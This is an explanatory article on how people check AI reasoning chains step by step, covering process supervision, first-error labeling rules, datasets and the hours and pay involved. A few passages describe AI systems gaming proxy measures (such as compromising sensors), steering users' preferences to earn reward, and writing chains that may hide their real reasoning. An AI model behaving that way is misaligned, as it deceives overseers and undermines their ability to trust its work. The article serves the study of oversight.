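# Human effort needed to verify long AI reasoning chains

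## What people do when they check a chain of reasoning

Large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, usually work through a hard question in writing before they answer it. The written steps from question to answer are called a reasoning chain. A chain can be three lines of algebra, a proof of many pages, a program or an argument for a policy. A computer can check every inference in a formal proof written in a language such as Lean. But most chains are in ordinary prose and informal mathematics, so anyone who wants to rely on one has to read it or find someone competent who will. The effort this takes, and the assurance it provides, depend on what the reader does at each line.

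A step is the smallest piece of a chain that a checker judges separately. A section is a group of consecutive steps that together do one sub-task. Steps have no natural size. Lee and Hockenmaier (2025) note in their survey of the field, *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces*, that simple rules such as "one sentence, one step" can produce steps of inconsistent size because models format their writing differently.

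A chain is correct only if all its steps are. *Hard2Verify* (2025) collects model-written solutions to difficult mathematics problems, with human judgments on every step. It includes 72 solutions by Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. More than half of the steps in them were right, but only four of the solutions were right throughout.

### A small example

Suppose a model has to solve x² = 3x and writes:

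1. Divide both sides by x.
2. This gives x = 3.
3. So x = 3 is the only solution.

The equation has two solutions, since x = 0 also satisfies it. The chain loses x = 0 at step 1. Dividing by x is legitimate only if x is not zero, and nothing before step 1 rules zero out. Step 1 is therefore the first error: the earliest step that is wrong or unjustified, given what precedes it. Step 2 follows validly from step 1, because x² divided by x is x and 3x divided by x is 3. Step 3 follows as well if one grants the division, although what it states is false. A checker who began reading at step 2 would find no faulty inference. (A sound chain would rewrite the equation as x(x − 3) = 0 and observe that one of the two factors must be zero.)

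Developers train models on judgments about chains like this one. Outcome supervision gives feedback only on the final result. A program compares "x = 3" with the answer key, finds that 0 is missing, and marks the solution wrong. Process supervision gives feedback on each step, so the model also learns that the error is in the division. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) made the first comprehensive comparison of the two on a language task. Because human labels on steps are expensive, developers use them to train a process reward model, which scores the steps of solutions no person has read. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) scores a whole solution by multiplying the probabilities that each step is correct, so one bad step is enough to make the score low. If its model gave the three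 steps above 0.1, 0.9 and 0.9, the solution would score 0.081.

### Three questions about a step

A person who commissions a check can ask the checker whether a step is true, whether the earlier steps justify it, or whether it uses a method a person would endorse. The answers can differ for the same step, and a checker who isn't told which question to answer will choose one.

Step 3 above is false but follows from step 2. A step can also be true without being justified by the steps before it. In *How do mathematicians determine if an argument is a valid proof?*, Weber (2008) asked eight mathematicians to judge a student's five-line proof that if 3 divides n², then 3 divides n. The student wrote n·n = 3x and concluded at once that 3 divides n. The conclusion is true, and all eight knew the theorem that would fill the gap (a prime that divides a product divides one of its factors). Five still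 called the proof invalid, two called it valid with reservations, and one said he could not judge without knowing what the student's class had already proved.

Lee and Hockenmaier make finer distinctions. They ask whether a step agrees with the facts given in the question, whether it follows from earlier steps without error, whether everything it relies on has already appeared, and whether it helps to reach the right answer. In their example, the step "Albert Einstein died in 1965" contradicts the question if the question gives 1955 as the year of his death. If earlier steps say that he was born in 1879 and died at 76, the step is an inference error.

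The question checkers are asked can change which step they mark as the first error. Uesato and colleagues told their annotators to mark the first step that was incorrect or that had to be undone to reach the correct solution, which in the example is step 1. *PROCESSBENCH* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a test of how well models find errors in mathematical solutions, counts unwarranted assumptions and missing conditions as errors, which also points to step 1. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues, 2026) records the first step that commits to a false claim and accepts a plausible claim even if its support is incomplete. A checker following this rule could accept the division and mark step 3. Error counts from studies with different rules are therefore not directly comparable.

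A person can agree that every step in a chain of reasoning is correct and still not endorse the approach. A model could solve x² = 3x by testing every whole number from −1,000 to 1,000, finding 0 and 3, and citing the theorem that a quadratic equation has at most two solutions. Every step would be true and justified, but few teachers would want to see this solution. Lightman and colleagues asked labelers whether each step was both correct and reasonable. Labelers could mark a step "neutral" if, for example, it was a poor suggestion but still technically valid.

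This is mostly a question of style in school algebra, but it matters for safety because of what training rewards. *The spectrum* (2022), an essay by Ought, a research group working on AI for reasoning tasks, gives an early version of the argument. People usually measure outcomes by proxy, and it may be easier for a capable enough system to raise the measure than to do the work, for instance by compromising the sensors that report the result. The alternative is to trust a result because one understands the method. Engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work for this reason, before they had any outcome to look at.

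Uesato and colleagues also argue that an assistant rewarded for users' overall satisfaction has an incentive to steer them towards preferences that are easier to satisfy. If people instead reward each action on its merits, an action gains no reward from changing users' preferences later, so training does not optimize for that change. Lightman and colleagues make the same case for reasoning, where process supervision directly rewards a "human-endorsed chain-of-thought". OpenAI's announcement of that work, *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023), warns that outcome supervision "may reward an unaligned process".

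Proponents of this argument acknowledge several limits. A person can endorse only what they understand, so checking requires more expertise as the work gets harder. Uesato and colleagues also caution that the written chain may not represent the model's internal reasoning, most of which happens inside the network, and that this matters especially where deception is possible. A checker who endorses every step has approved the text, but even careful reading can't establish whether the model reached its answer that way.

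### Why a right answer does not settle the matter

The easiest way to check a chain is to compare its answer with one already known to be right, but this can miss flawed reasoning. For example, a chain might look for the largest solution of x² = 3x by dividing both sides by x. It gets 3, which is correct, so the check doesn't reveal that dividing by x dropped the solution x = 0. The same method gives −3 for x² = −3x, whose largest solution is 0.

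A process error is a wrong step in a solution, whether or not the final answer is right. Among the right-answer solutions that Zheng and colleagues collected, 3.5% contained a process error on grade-school problems, 18.8% and 32.2% on two sets of competition problems, and 51.8% on the hardest set. The solutions came from openly available Qwen and Llama models of 2024, which are weak by present standards, so the rise with difficulty is probably a better guide to current models than the percentages themselves.

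More recently, Yeadon and colleagues had GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each solve 79 hard physics questions. Of the 237 solutions, 154 reached the right answer, and 24 of those (16%) contained a false step. The 16% figure does not show how much models have improved since 2024, because the subject is different and the definition of an error is narrower. It may also be somewhat low, because the researchers labeled errors with the right answers in view, which could have made subtle ones easier to miss.

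Most of the 24 errors did little damage. Eight occurred in an exploratory passage or were repaired before the conclusion, seven concerned side claims, and seven were calculation slips that did not change the conclusion. Only two undermined the argument for the answer. One of these was in a question about whether a mute raises or lowers a violin's resonance frequency. The model answered that the frequency goes down because the amplitude decreases. The frequency does go down, but because the mute adds mass.

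A reader who wants only the number can tolerate nearly all of these errors, but one who wants to reuse or teach the method cannot. The comparison does not help at all with a proof, because the conclusion is known from the start and the reader needs the reasoning itself.

An answer key can also make checking look better than it is. On the physics solutions, a checker who only compared answers would catch 83 of the 107 flawed solutions and accept the other 24, which contain a false step but reach the right answer. Yeadon and colleagues saw much the same pattern in AI models that judge another model's reasoning. Telling eight of these verifiers the right answer raised the share of wrong-answer solutions they flagged by 30 percentage points. It did not detectably improve their results on the 24 right-answer solutions, though that is a small sample.

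Uesato and colleagues found some evidence that training on answers alone makes a model more likely to reach right answers through wrong steps. They compared a model trained only on whether its final answers were right with one trained to imitate solutions worked out by people. The two got nearly the same share of final answers wrong (23.5% and 22.3%). Among right answers, 19.8% of the first model's solutions contained a wrong step, against 11.4% of the second's. One of the first model's solutions reached the correct count of 12 face masks but included the statement "there are 2 days in a day". The raters disagreed enough that the ranges around the two step-error rates overlap widely.

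### Where the effort goes

Checking a chain of reasoning involves reading it, reconstructing reasoning that the author left out, looking back at earlier results, deciding whether the reasoning is correct, and resolving disagreements with other checkers. The most detailed observations are of mathematicians reading short proofs written by people. It is uncertain how well these observations apply to long chains written by models, but they show that reading the words is a small part of checking.

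Mathematicians do not always read a proof in full. Weber and Mejia-Ramos (2011), in *Why and how mathematicians read proofs*, interviewed nine of them and identified three strategies: relying on the authority of others who have read the proof, reading line by line, and reading it as a set of modules. The first strategy is not available for a chain that a model has just written, because no one has read it yet.

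Experts probably spend much of their time on reconstruction. Weber's eight mathematicians thought aloud as they read, and together they met 225 assertions that they could reasonably judge. They accepted 122 at once, rejected 20 and could not decide on six. They accepted the remaining 77, about a third, only after supplying reasoning of their own. In 15 of these cases they built a small proof, in 33 they found an informal justification, in 19 they worked from examples, and the other ten fitted no category. Of the 77, 71 came from the more advanced arguments, which suggests that as arguments get harder, this part of the work grows faster than the page count. Similarly, the doctoral-level annotators whom Zheng and colleagues hired became hesitant and slow when they did not know how to solve the problem themselves, and the researchers eventually gave them reference solutions.

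Inglis and Alcock, in *Expert and Novice Approaches to Reading Mathematical Proofs*, divide the work of checking a line into three tasks: noticing that it needs a justification, inferring what the justification is, and evaluating it. At step 1 of the algebra example, the reader has to notice that division needs a condition, work out that the condition is x ≠ 0, and find that nothing guarantees it.

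The second and third of those tasks require the reader to go back to earlier lines. Inglis and Alcock tracked the eyes of 12 mathematicians and 18 first-year undergraduates as they judged six proofs. The mathematicians moved between lines 78.8 times per proof on average and the students 53.3 times, and most of the extra movement was back and forth between neighboring lines. In a long chain, the result that a line depends on may be many pages back, and we can learn little about the effort of finding it from eye movements on a nine-line proof.

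People who check proofs do not always describe accurately how they do it. Several of the mathematicians Weber studied said that they first skim a proof for the overall picture. Inglis and Alcock saw no sign of this. On average, half of a mathematician's reading time had passed before their eyes reached the last line. One participant described herself as a skimmer after a session in which she had not skimmed. An auditor who wants to know how checkers spend their hours should time the work rather than rely on asking them afterwards.

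A checker has to decide how much confidence is enough to accept a step. One of Weber's mathematicians accepted that 3ᵃ + 1 leaves remainder 2 on division by 8 for every even a after trying a = 2. The claim is true, but one case does not prove it. The threshold also depends on how much the checker trusts the author. Four of the eight mathematicians said they were readier to assume an odd-looking line was wrong if a student had written it, and one explained that he would work hard to justify the same line from a colleague. Nobody has settled whether checkers should treat a language model like a student or a colleague, and the choice affects how many hours they spend and how many errors they miss.

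When two checkers disagree, someone has to settle the matter with a further review, called adjudication. Even careful checkers can disagree. The 12 mathematicians in the eye-tracking study split six to six on one proof, and some of those who explained their judgments objected that the proof did not make clear which definitions and results it took for granted. Someone has to decide what the author may assume, because another reader's verdict would not resolve that objection.

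Adjudication can take up much of the budget. Yeadon and colleagues needed it to label 42 of their 237 solutions, including 16 of the 24 that had a right answer and a false step. A human reader matters most for those 24, because checking them against an answer key would not reveal the false step.

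## Choosing what counts as a step and when to stop reading

The workload of an audit depends largely on two decisions made before reading starts: where to divide the chain into steps, and whether to keep reading after finding an error. Researchers who collect judgments on chains have had to make both decisions, and their datasets show the effects of each choice.

### Where to cut

Most researchers split a reasoning chain into steps at blank lines, because models tend to leave one between thoughts. *TRACES* (2026), which presents a method for stopping models from reasoning longer than necessary, lists the main alternatives: splitting at every sentence, telling the model to write a marker between steps, or having a model divide the finished text.

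The definition of a step changes the number of judgments a good deal. In *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2025) sorted the steps of long chains by the kind of thinking they contain. Splitting at blank lines divided 931 chains on problems from AIME, an American high-school mathematics contest, into 177,687 steps, or about 191 per chain. At a minute a step, one person would need almost 3,000 hours to judge them. Splitting a sample of 100 chains at sentences instead gave 63% more steps, each needing its own verdict. The hours would probably rise by less than 63%, since a sentence takes less time to read than a paragraph. Chen and colleagues used a model for most of the labeling, and people supplied 9,841 of the 277,534 labels.

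Splitting reasoning into smaller steps can also make a step harder to judge. *StepWiser* (Xiong, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) points out that models often put a blank line before and after an equation, which separates the equation from the words that introduce it. One step in the paper's example consists only of "Similarly, for the second term, we have:", which nobody can mark right or wrong.

Xiong and colleagues trained two small models to divide their own solutions into steps that each serve one purpose. The average number of steps fell from 9.6 to 6.0 for one model and from 9.9 to 6.8 for the other, with almost no change in accuracy. The solutions became 4–5% longer, so a human checker would have slightly more to read but about a third fewer steps to judge. The gain might be larger for models that reason at length before answering, whose chains often exceed 150 steps when split at blank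 lines. Xiong and colleagues did not test any such models.

Steps can also be too large. According to *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025), judging a program one function at a time gives little information about where a fault is, but judging it line by line loses the context that gives each line its meaning.

An auditor can ask a model to divide a chain into steps, but the model may alter the text. *Reasoning Jury* (2026), in which several models judge a chain together, avoids this method for that reason and because repeated runs divide the same chain in different places. Xiong and colleagues had a model divide their training examples and kept only the divisions that reproduced the original text exactly. Making that comparison with a program takes almost no effort, so there is little reason to skip it.

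Dividing reasoning into numbered segments can help a person find the passage to check. *TuringSpace* (2026) tests spatial reasoning with interactive CAPTCHA puzzles. To find out why models failed, it divides the reasoning in each failed attempt into numbered segments of at most about 500 characters, with a median of 217 segments per attempt. Claude Opus 5.5 read all 293 attempts and cited the segment where the decisive wrong belief first appeared. A researcher on the project then checked the labels for 50 attempts against the logs and agreed with 92% of them. A person can go straight to the cited segment instead of judging every segment, but someone who reads only the cited passages may miss an earlier error that the model overlooked.

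### PRM800K and the rule of stopping at the first error

Lightman and colleagues collected the human judgments in PRM800K in 2023 to train their process reward model. Labeling stopped at the first error in a solution, a rule that many later datasets follow. The full release has 1,085,590 labels on the steps of 101,599 solutions to problems from MATH, a standard set of competition problems. They dropped labels used for quality control and steps that a labeler could not complete, which left about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions, or roughly 11 per solution. Splitting the solutions into steps was easy because they had trained the model that wrote them to put each step on its own line.

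Labelers marked each step positive, neutral or negative. The main text of the paper reserves "neutral" for ambiguous steps. The summary of the labeling instructions is stricter: a neutral step must be appropriate, reasonable and correct, and contain only computations that a reader can verify easily. A positive step must also make progress towards the solution, and everything else is negative. A correct step with too much calculation to verify easily is therefore negative, so the model has to show its work. How the researchers then counted neutral steps made little difference. With their preferred scoring method, the reward model picked out a correct answer for 78.2% of test problems when neutral steps counted as good and 77.4% when they counted as bad.

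The first phase of the work went badly. At each step of a solution, labelers judged several possible next steps, and if all of them were negative they could write their own. The solution then continued from a randomly chosen positive step, or from a neutral one if there were no positives. Many solutions got stuck in long runs of neutral steps that were reasonable but made no progress. Lightman and colleagues write that labelers "spent a lot of time supervising long uninteresting solutions". This phase produced about 40,000 labels, 5% of the dataset.

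In the second phase, the model wrote whole solutions in advance, and labelers stopped at the first negative step. To join, labelers had to agree with the researchers at least 75% of the time on a 30-question screening test, for which the researchers had already marked the steps that could reasonably count as wrong. Each of the ten rounds of labeling included another 10 to 20 of these pre-marked problems, mixed in at random, and the researchers removed labelers whose quality slipped too far. A 75% threshold may be good enough for training data, where some mistakes average out, but an auditor who has to act on a single verdict would want a higher threshold or a second reader.

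The researchers also chose which solutions to show. In each round they picked "convincing wrong-answer solutions", which reached a wrong final answer but got a high score from the current reward model. Unless the automatic grading was mistaken, such a solution contains a wrong step and the reward model scored it too high. Only 13.2% of the solutions in the second phase reached the right answer, compared with 85.1% in the first. Even so, 74.1% of the second-phase step labels were correct, since a wrong solution can have many correct steps before its first error.

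Lightman and colleagues estimate that a reward model needs about 2.6 times as many labeled solutions when they are chosen at random as when they are selected this way. The estimate comes from a simulation, because running the comparison with people would have cost too much. The large reward model, in place of people, labeled the solutions used to train smaller reward models. A small selector model scored 1,000 solutions to each problem. In each training set, 80% of the solutions were convincing but had wrong answers, and the other 20% were the most convincing of those that remained. The model trained on the largest of these sets did slightly worse than the trend predicted. The researchers also tried retraining the selector between rounds, as they had done with the reward model in the human project, but this was unstable and brought no gain.

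An auditor can use only part of this method. Picking out wrong answers requires an answer key, which does not exist for a proof. The selected solutions are also unrepresentative by design, so the share that contain errors can't be used to estimate how often the model errs in ordinary use.

### How much reading the rule saves

One of the two reasons Lightman and colleagues give for stopping at the first error is that it makes the comparison with outcome supervision cleaner. Both kinds of feedback then provide the same information about a correct solution. Both also show that an incorrect solution contains a mistake, and process supervision adds only the location of the first one.

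The other reason to stop at the first mistake is that marking it adds almost no work. Without an answer key, a person who has to decide whether a solution is correct must read until they find a mistake or reach the end. If they find one, they only have to write down its position. This argument did not apply to most of the MATH problems, where a program could compare final answers automatically. Lightman and colleagues had harder domains in mind, and the reasoning seems right for proofs and open-ended arguments.

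How much the rule saves compared with reading everything depends on how often steps are wrong. Suppose a chain has n steps, each step has probability p of being wrong if all the earlier ones are right, and the reader misses nothing. The reader always reads step 1. They reach step 2 only if step 1 is right, which has probability 1 − p, and step 3 only if the first two are right, which has probability (1 − p)². Adding up the probabilities of reaching each step gives the expected number of steps read:

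1 + (1 − p) + (1 − p)² + … + (1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹ = (1 − (1 − p)ⁿ) / p

| Error rate per step | Steps read, chain of 20 | Steps read, chain of 200 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8.8 | 10.0 |
| 1% | 18.2 | 86.6 |
| 0.1% | 19.8 | 181.4 |

In a 20-step chain with a 10% error rate per step, a reader who stops at the first error reads 8.8 steps on average and skips more than half the chain. At 1%, they read 18.2 steps and skip only 9%. Stopping early saves reading only when a chain contains an error, and at 1% about 82% of 20-step chains have none, so the reader has to finish them. Early stopping therefore saves less as models improve. When errors are rare, the share of reading saved is roughly half the expected number of errors in the chain, or np/2 for n steps with error rate p.

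Stopping at the first error saves more reading on longer chains, because they offer more chances for an error. However long the chain is, the auditor reads at most 1/p steps on average, where p is the error rate per step. At an error rate of 1%, that is 100 steps. But the saving comes only from chains the auditor rejects, and an auditor who needs a sound 200-step chain still has to read all 200 steps.

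Real readers miss some errors, so they read further than the formula predicts. If a reader misses half of all errors and keeps reading each time, the effective error rate is p/2. In the first row of the table, this raises the average number of steps read in a 20-step chain from 8.8 to 12.8. The reader also accepts some wrong chains, which is a bigger problem than the extra reading.

Assuming a constant error rate is also a simplification. In *Hard2Verify*, errors tended to appear in the middle of solutions, after a few sound steps. Stopping early saves less than the formula suggests if errors come late, and more if they come early.

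An auditor who stops reading each chain at its first error can still estimate the error rate, p, by dividing the number of first errors found by the number of steps read. For 100 chains of 20 steps at an error rate of 10%, a reader who makes no mistakes would expect to find about 88 first errors in 878 steps. The chains must be a random sample, and the estimate covers only steps with no earlier error in the chain.

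### What to do after an error

The case for stopping at an error is strongest when everything after the error depends on it. *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (2025) gives an example in which a model simplifies a logical expression and drops a pair of parentheses at step 2. Some later steps are valid for the new expression but not for the original one, so they could equally well be called right or wrong. The researchers kept each chain only up to its first error, so they didn't have to label such steps.

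In a long chain, a model may make an error and correct it later. For example, it might divide x² = 3x by x, write three more lines, and then add the missing solution x = 0. A reader who stopped at the division would reject a chain that ends with a correct and justified answer.

*Beyond the First Error* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2025) proposes two rules for such chains. A step counts as wrong if it builds on an earlier error, even if the inference is valid, and as right if it corrects the error or starts afresh with a sound approach. To apply these rules, a reader has to read to the end and keep track of which steps depend on which.

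Yang and colleagues tested three existing process reward models on solutions that reached the right answer. When every step was right, the models judged 98%, 93% and 79% of the solutions correct. When the solution contained an error and then corrected it, the figures fell to 88%, 59% and 27%. The researchers suspect this is partly because the models were trained to treat everything after a first error as wrong. People can follow a correction, but they wouldn't see it if they were told to stop at the first error.

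The case for collecting labels beyond the first error as training data is less clear. Yang and colleagues trained one reward model on labels for whole solutions and another on the same solutions cut off at the first error. Choosing among 64 candidate answers, the first model got 79.2% of 500 MATH problems right and the second got 78.0%. On the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME, they differed by one problem. When the second model was given extra solutions to equalize the number of labels, it matched the first on MATH but got two fewer AIME problems right. The labels came from OpenAI's o1, so the comparison doesn't measure human hours. The results suggest that labels after an error are about as useful for training as the same number of labels on new solutions.

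The error count also depends on how steps after a mistake are labelled. *Hard2Verify* labels every step and counts anything derived from an earlier mistake as wrong. *Taking the PULSE of Medical Reasoning* (2026) counts a step as wrong only if the step itself makes a false or unsupported factual claim, including one repeated from earlier. If a 20-step chain has a mistake at step 5 and all the later steps depend on it, the first rule gives 16 wrong steps, while the second could give just one if no later step repeats the false claim.

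### Reading a summary instead

Another way to deal with long, wandering chains is to shorten them first. In *OPV*, Wu, Kong and colleagues (2025) had a model rewrite each chain as a short solution, and experts looked for the first error in the short version. They trained an AI verifier, the "outcome-based process verifier" (OPV), on the experts' labels.

The chains came from reasoning models in the DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen families. These models end their reasoning with a summary, but the researchers found that it left out crucial steps. They had another model, DeepSeek-V3, summarize the full reasoning instead, keeping calculations and case analyses and leaving out failed attempts, repeated calculations and assumptions that were later abandoned. They told it to write 5 to 15 steps, or two or three if the solution was very brief. The average in the test set was about seven.

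Wu and colleagues spent most of their experts' time on solutions that the current version of OPV found hard to judge. The verifier judged each solution several times, and its consistency score was the share of runs that gave the most common verdict. If three of eight runs put the first error at step 4, and no other verdict came up as often, the score would be 3/8, or 0.375. The cutoff for sending a low-scoring solution to the experts was 0.25 in the first stage and 0.5 in the second, so this one would have qualified only in the second. These uncertain cases made up 80% of each batch. The other 20% were chosen at random from solutions on which the verifier was consistent, because a verifier can be consistently wrong. Unlike the selection method in PRM800K, this one needs no answer key.

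Three experts independently read each solution alongside a reference solution, marked the first error and briefly explained it. They were to accept a flawed step if two or three sentences would fix it. The researchers kept a solution as correct only if all three experts found no error, and as wrong only if at least two marked errors within two steps of each other. They collected more than 40,000 annotated solutions, which implies about 120,000 readings.

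About 2,200 of these solutions form a test set. For those with an error, the experts agreed as follows:

| Level of problem | Solutions with an error | Average steps | Average position of first error | All three experts agreed | Two of three agreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| School (K–12) | 82 | 6.74 | 3.25 | 76.8% | 23.2% |
| High-school competition | 398 | 7.43 | 2.97 | 85.4% | 14.6% |
| Undergraduate | 600 | 6.73 | 2.49 | 100% | 0% |

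These figures overstate how well experts agree. Agreement on correct solutions would be 100% at every level, but only because the researchers discarded any solution in which some experts saw an error and others did not. The perfect agreement on undergraduate problems probably also reflects the choice of test cases, since there is no obvious reason for experts to disagree more about school mathematics. Someone training a verifier can discard disputed cases, but an auditor usually can't, and those cases may matter most.

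Summarizing also changes what the experts judge, because it leaves out errors in abandoned attempts. That is harmless if the auditor only wants to know whether the final argument holds, but not if the auditor wants to learn how the model reasons.

A more serious worry is that the summarizer may fix flaws in the argument. Wu and colleagues told it not to add anything new, but they also told it to leave no logical gaps and described the text as a "standard solution", which suggests that the text is correct. A model with these instructions might well add the missing case x = 0 when it summarizes the chain that divides x² = 3x by x. The experts would then approve an argument that was not in the original chain.

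A summary can also make a correct solution look wrong. Wu and colleagues ran OPV on 674,000 mathematical solutions from a public dataset. It flagged 53,700 of them, and experts examined a random 50 of those and confirmed errors in 44. The other six solutions were correct, but two of them had summaries that left gaps in the logic. To save money, the researchers had used the solving model's own summaries here, and DeepSeek-V3's might have been better. Because the experts examined only flagged solutions, they could not find errors that a summary had repaired, which OPV would have had no reason to flag.

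A program can confirm that a chain cut into pieces still has all its words, but there is no such test for a summary. An auditor who relies on summaries should pay someone to compare a sample of them with the full chains. It would help if the summarizer cited the passages behind each step, just as the numbered segments in *TuringSpace* let researchers check every quotation against the log.

### Choosing a rule

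The third option, besides stopping at the first error and labeling every step, is to label sections. He, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Detect Errors in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning?*, divided chains into an average of 16 sections and had annotators mark the first wrong step within any section that contained an error. To compare the three, take a chain of 200 steps in 16 sections. It makes an error at step 40, corrects it at step 60 and makes no others. A careful reader would do the following:

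| Rule | Verdicts given | Share of text read | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop at the first error | 40 | 20% (if steps are of equal length) | Rejects the chain, with the position of the error |
| Label every step | 200 | 100% | Records the error, the steps that rely on it and the correction |
| Label sections | 16, plus the position of the error in each faulty section | 100% | Records which sections contain errors and whether a later one corrects them |

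Stopping at the first error is the best choice if any error is enough to reject the chain, as with a proof submitted in final form. It is a poor choice for raw reasoning, where models try approaches and later revise them. Readers could instead forgive an error if the chain corrects it later, and Wu and colleagues give their AI verifier a similar instruction. However, a person following this rule would have to keep reading after every error to look for a correction, which would lose most of the effort saved by stopping early.

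Labeling every step is worth the effort if someone will repair the chain or wants to learn what kinds of mistakes a model makes and whether it recovers from them. Most of the extra labels are unnecessary if the reader only needs to accept or reject the chain.

Sections reduce the number of verdicts but not the amount of reading, and a single verdict on a dozen steps makes it easier for a tired reader to skim. They make the most sense for chains with hundreds of small steps, where judging each one separately would take up much of the reader's time. An auditor can also combine the rules: use the sections to find the parts that the final answer relies on, then have an expert read only those parts, step by step, up to the first error. In the example, that could spare the expert most of the detour between steps 40 and 60. Whoever picks the relevant sections has to get the dependencies right, because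 an error in a section wrongly left out would go unread.

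## What expert checking costs in hours and money

Published figures for human checking range from about six minutes to two and a half hours per item. They measure different things, so an auditor needs to know what each one includes before using it in a budget.

### 500 hours for 200 solutions

*Hard2Verify* gives an unusually detailed account of the time expert checking takes. Salesforce researchers took 80 problems from recent mathematics contests. Almost half came from the shortlists for the International Mathematical Olympiad, and 12 came from the Putnam, a contest for undergraduates in the United States and Canada. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 each wrote one solution per problem, divided into steps. The researchers dropped unsuitable solutions, such as those with a few long, dense steps, and kept 200, with a total of 1,860 steps. Of these solutions, 78.5% are to open-ended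 problems, such as proofs.

The data company Turing supplied 52 annotators, 35 of whom had at least a graduate degree in mathematics or a related field. Each graded solution then went through three rounds of review. Grading took 90 minutes on average and review took 63. The longest solution took up to four hours.

The researchers put the total at over 500 hours. That fits 200 solutions at 153 minutes each (510 hours), but only if the 63 minutes of review cover all three rounds together. (At 63 minutes a round, the total would be 930 hours.) The work therefore took about 2.5 hours per solution, or 16 minutes per step, of which the first grading took just under ten minutes. The total probably leaves out the time the researchers spent writing the instructions, running a pilot over several rounds and spot-checking the batches as they arrived.

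The instructions help explain why a step took so long. When a solution cites a theorem, the annotator has to confirm that its conditions hold and that the solution applies it correctly. When a solution claims that a second case works like the first, the annotator has to check that claim. If a proof omits a case, there is no step to mark, so the annotator marks the conclusion as wrong and explains why.

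The steps are also large. An olympiad proof has only about nine, so one step can hold a whole paragraph of argument. An auditor shouldn't apply the 16-minute figure to chains cut at blank lines, where steps are much shorter. *Reasoning Jury* cuts chains in a similar way, and one model's chains on AIME problems averaged 154 steps of about 85 tokens, or perhaps 60 words, each. At 16 minutes a step, a person would need about 41 hours to check one of these chains, an estimate that is almost certainly far too high.

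### Two cheaper datasets

Kamoi, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating LLMs at Detecting Errors in LLM Responses*, spent about 90 hours checking 900 short responses, or six minutes each. The responses make up their dataset, ReaLMistake, and were written by GPT-4 and Llama 2 70B for three tasks: writing a mathematics word problem that meets a list of requirements, checking a claim against evidence, and answering a factual question that may rest on a false premise. The annotators were 14 faculty members and graduate students. For each response, one annotator gave an overall judgment and explained any errors, and another verified the result. It is unclear whether the six minutes include the second annotator's time.

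The figure is low partly because of how the researchers chose the tasks. They excluded any that required expert knowledge or very long texts, because annotators would have found them too difficult. A typical case has about 420 tokens, or roughly 300 words, including the prompt. Six minutes is a fair estimate only for short material that an educated person can check without special training.

*MathDebugger* (Liang, Qiang and colleagues, 2025) reports the cost of labeling but not the hours. Labels for 4,000 mathematics questions and 2,000 answers cost about $50,000 over two months, or $8.33 an item. Models wrote the items based on grade-school and competition problems, and half of the questions are faulty, for instance because they leave out a condition or contradict themselves. The workforce was 30 graduate students in science and engineering and ten reviewers. Annotators solved each question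 before judging the item, and if it was faulty, they chose the type of error and wrote a justification.

Two annotators labeled each item before an expert reviewed it, so the $8.33 paid for at least three readings, at no more than $2.78 each. If a reading took six minutes, the pay would have been about $28 an hour. The actual price of a reading was probably lower, because the researchers also paid for work they excluded, namely the labels of any annotator whose accuracy fell below 90% and items with several independent errors.

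The table below converts between time and money at $60 an hour, so that a minute costs a dollar.

| Source | Items | Reported total | Minutes per item | Cost per item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Hard2Verify* | 200 olympiad solutions, judged step by step | Over 500 hours | 153 | $153 (converted) |
| Kamoi and colleagues | 900 short responses, judged whole | About 90 hours | 6 | $6 (converted) |
| Liang and colleagues | 6,000 questions and answers, judged whole | About $50,000 | 8 (converted) | $8.33 |

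Lightman and colleagues published the number of labels in PRM800K but not what they cost. Later papers that call such labels expensive, including *LeanPRM* (Lafuente-Mercado, Rahman and colleagues, 2026), cite the 800,000 labels but give no dollar figure. At one minute per label and $60 an hour, the labels would have cost $800,000, but both figures are guesses.

### Why the figures differ

A solution in *Hard2Verify* took about 25 times as long to check as a case in ReaLMistake. Difficulty and length probably account for most of the gap, but the projects differ in too many ways to say how much each contributes.

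In *Hard2Verify*, three rounds of review added 70% to the time spent on grading. This was less time than one fresh grading would have taken, presumably because reviewers started from the existing verdicts. But a reviewer who has seen a verdict may be inclined to agree with it, so three reviews are probably a weaker check than three independent readings.

Reference solutions save time, and contest organizers publish them for free. A new research result has no reference solution, so an auditor must either solve the problem first, as Liang and colleagues asked their annotators to do, or pay someone to write a solution. Solving it is quick for a school exercise but may be impossible for an open problem. The recruitment platform Mercor's advertisement for senior mathematicians, *Mathematics Domain Expert* on jobRxiv, lists writing reference solutions and proofs among the duties, along with reviewing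 model output.

Written justifications also take time, but Kamoi et al. and Liang et al. required them only for errors. Errors were common in ReaLMistake, where between 62% and 81% of the responses in each part were faulty. An auditor whose chains are mostly sound would spend less time writing but no less time reading.

### What checkers are paid

The available pay figures are mostly advertised rates from job boards and the trade press, not records of what AI developers spent. Mercor's *Generalist (Must own MacBook)* offers $50 to $60 an hour to people with a master's degree, completed or in progress, or a bachelor's degree and a few years' experience. AITraining.jobs' *Geophysics Expert* offers $80 to $90 an hour for reviewing and designing tests of AI models on mineral exploration data. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) reports that recruiters are advertising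 $400 an hour for civil rights attorneys.

Rates for similar work vary widely between platforms. AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card* compares median advertised rates for posts open to US residents. On December 4, 2026, the highest-paying platform for law, medicine and finance offered $300 an hour and the lowest-paying offered $24. In a typical category, the highest-paying platform offered about four times as much as the lowest-paying. Some of this gap may reflect differences in seniority within a category. An auditor should get quotes for the particular expertise needed and expect to pay more than the advertised wage, since the platform presumably takes a margin.

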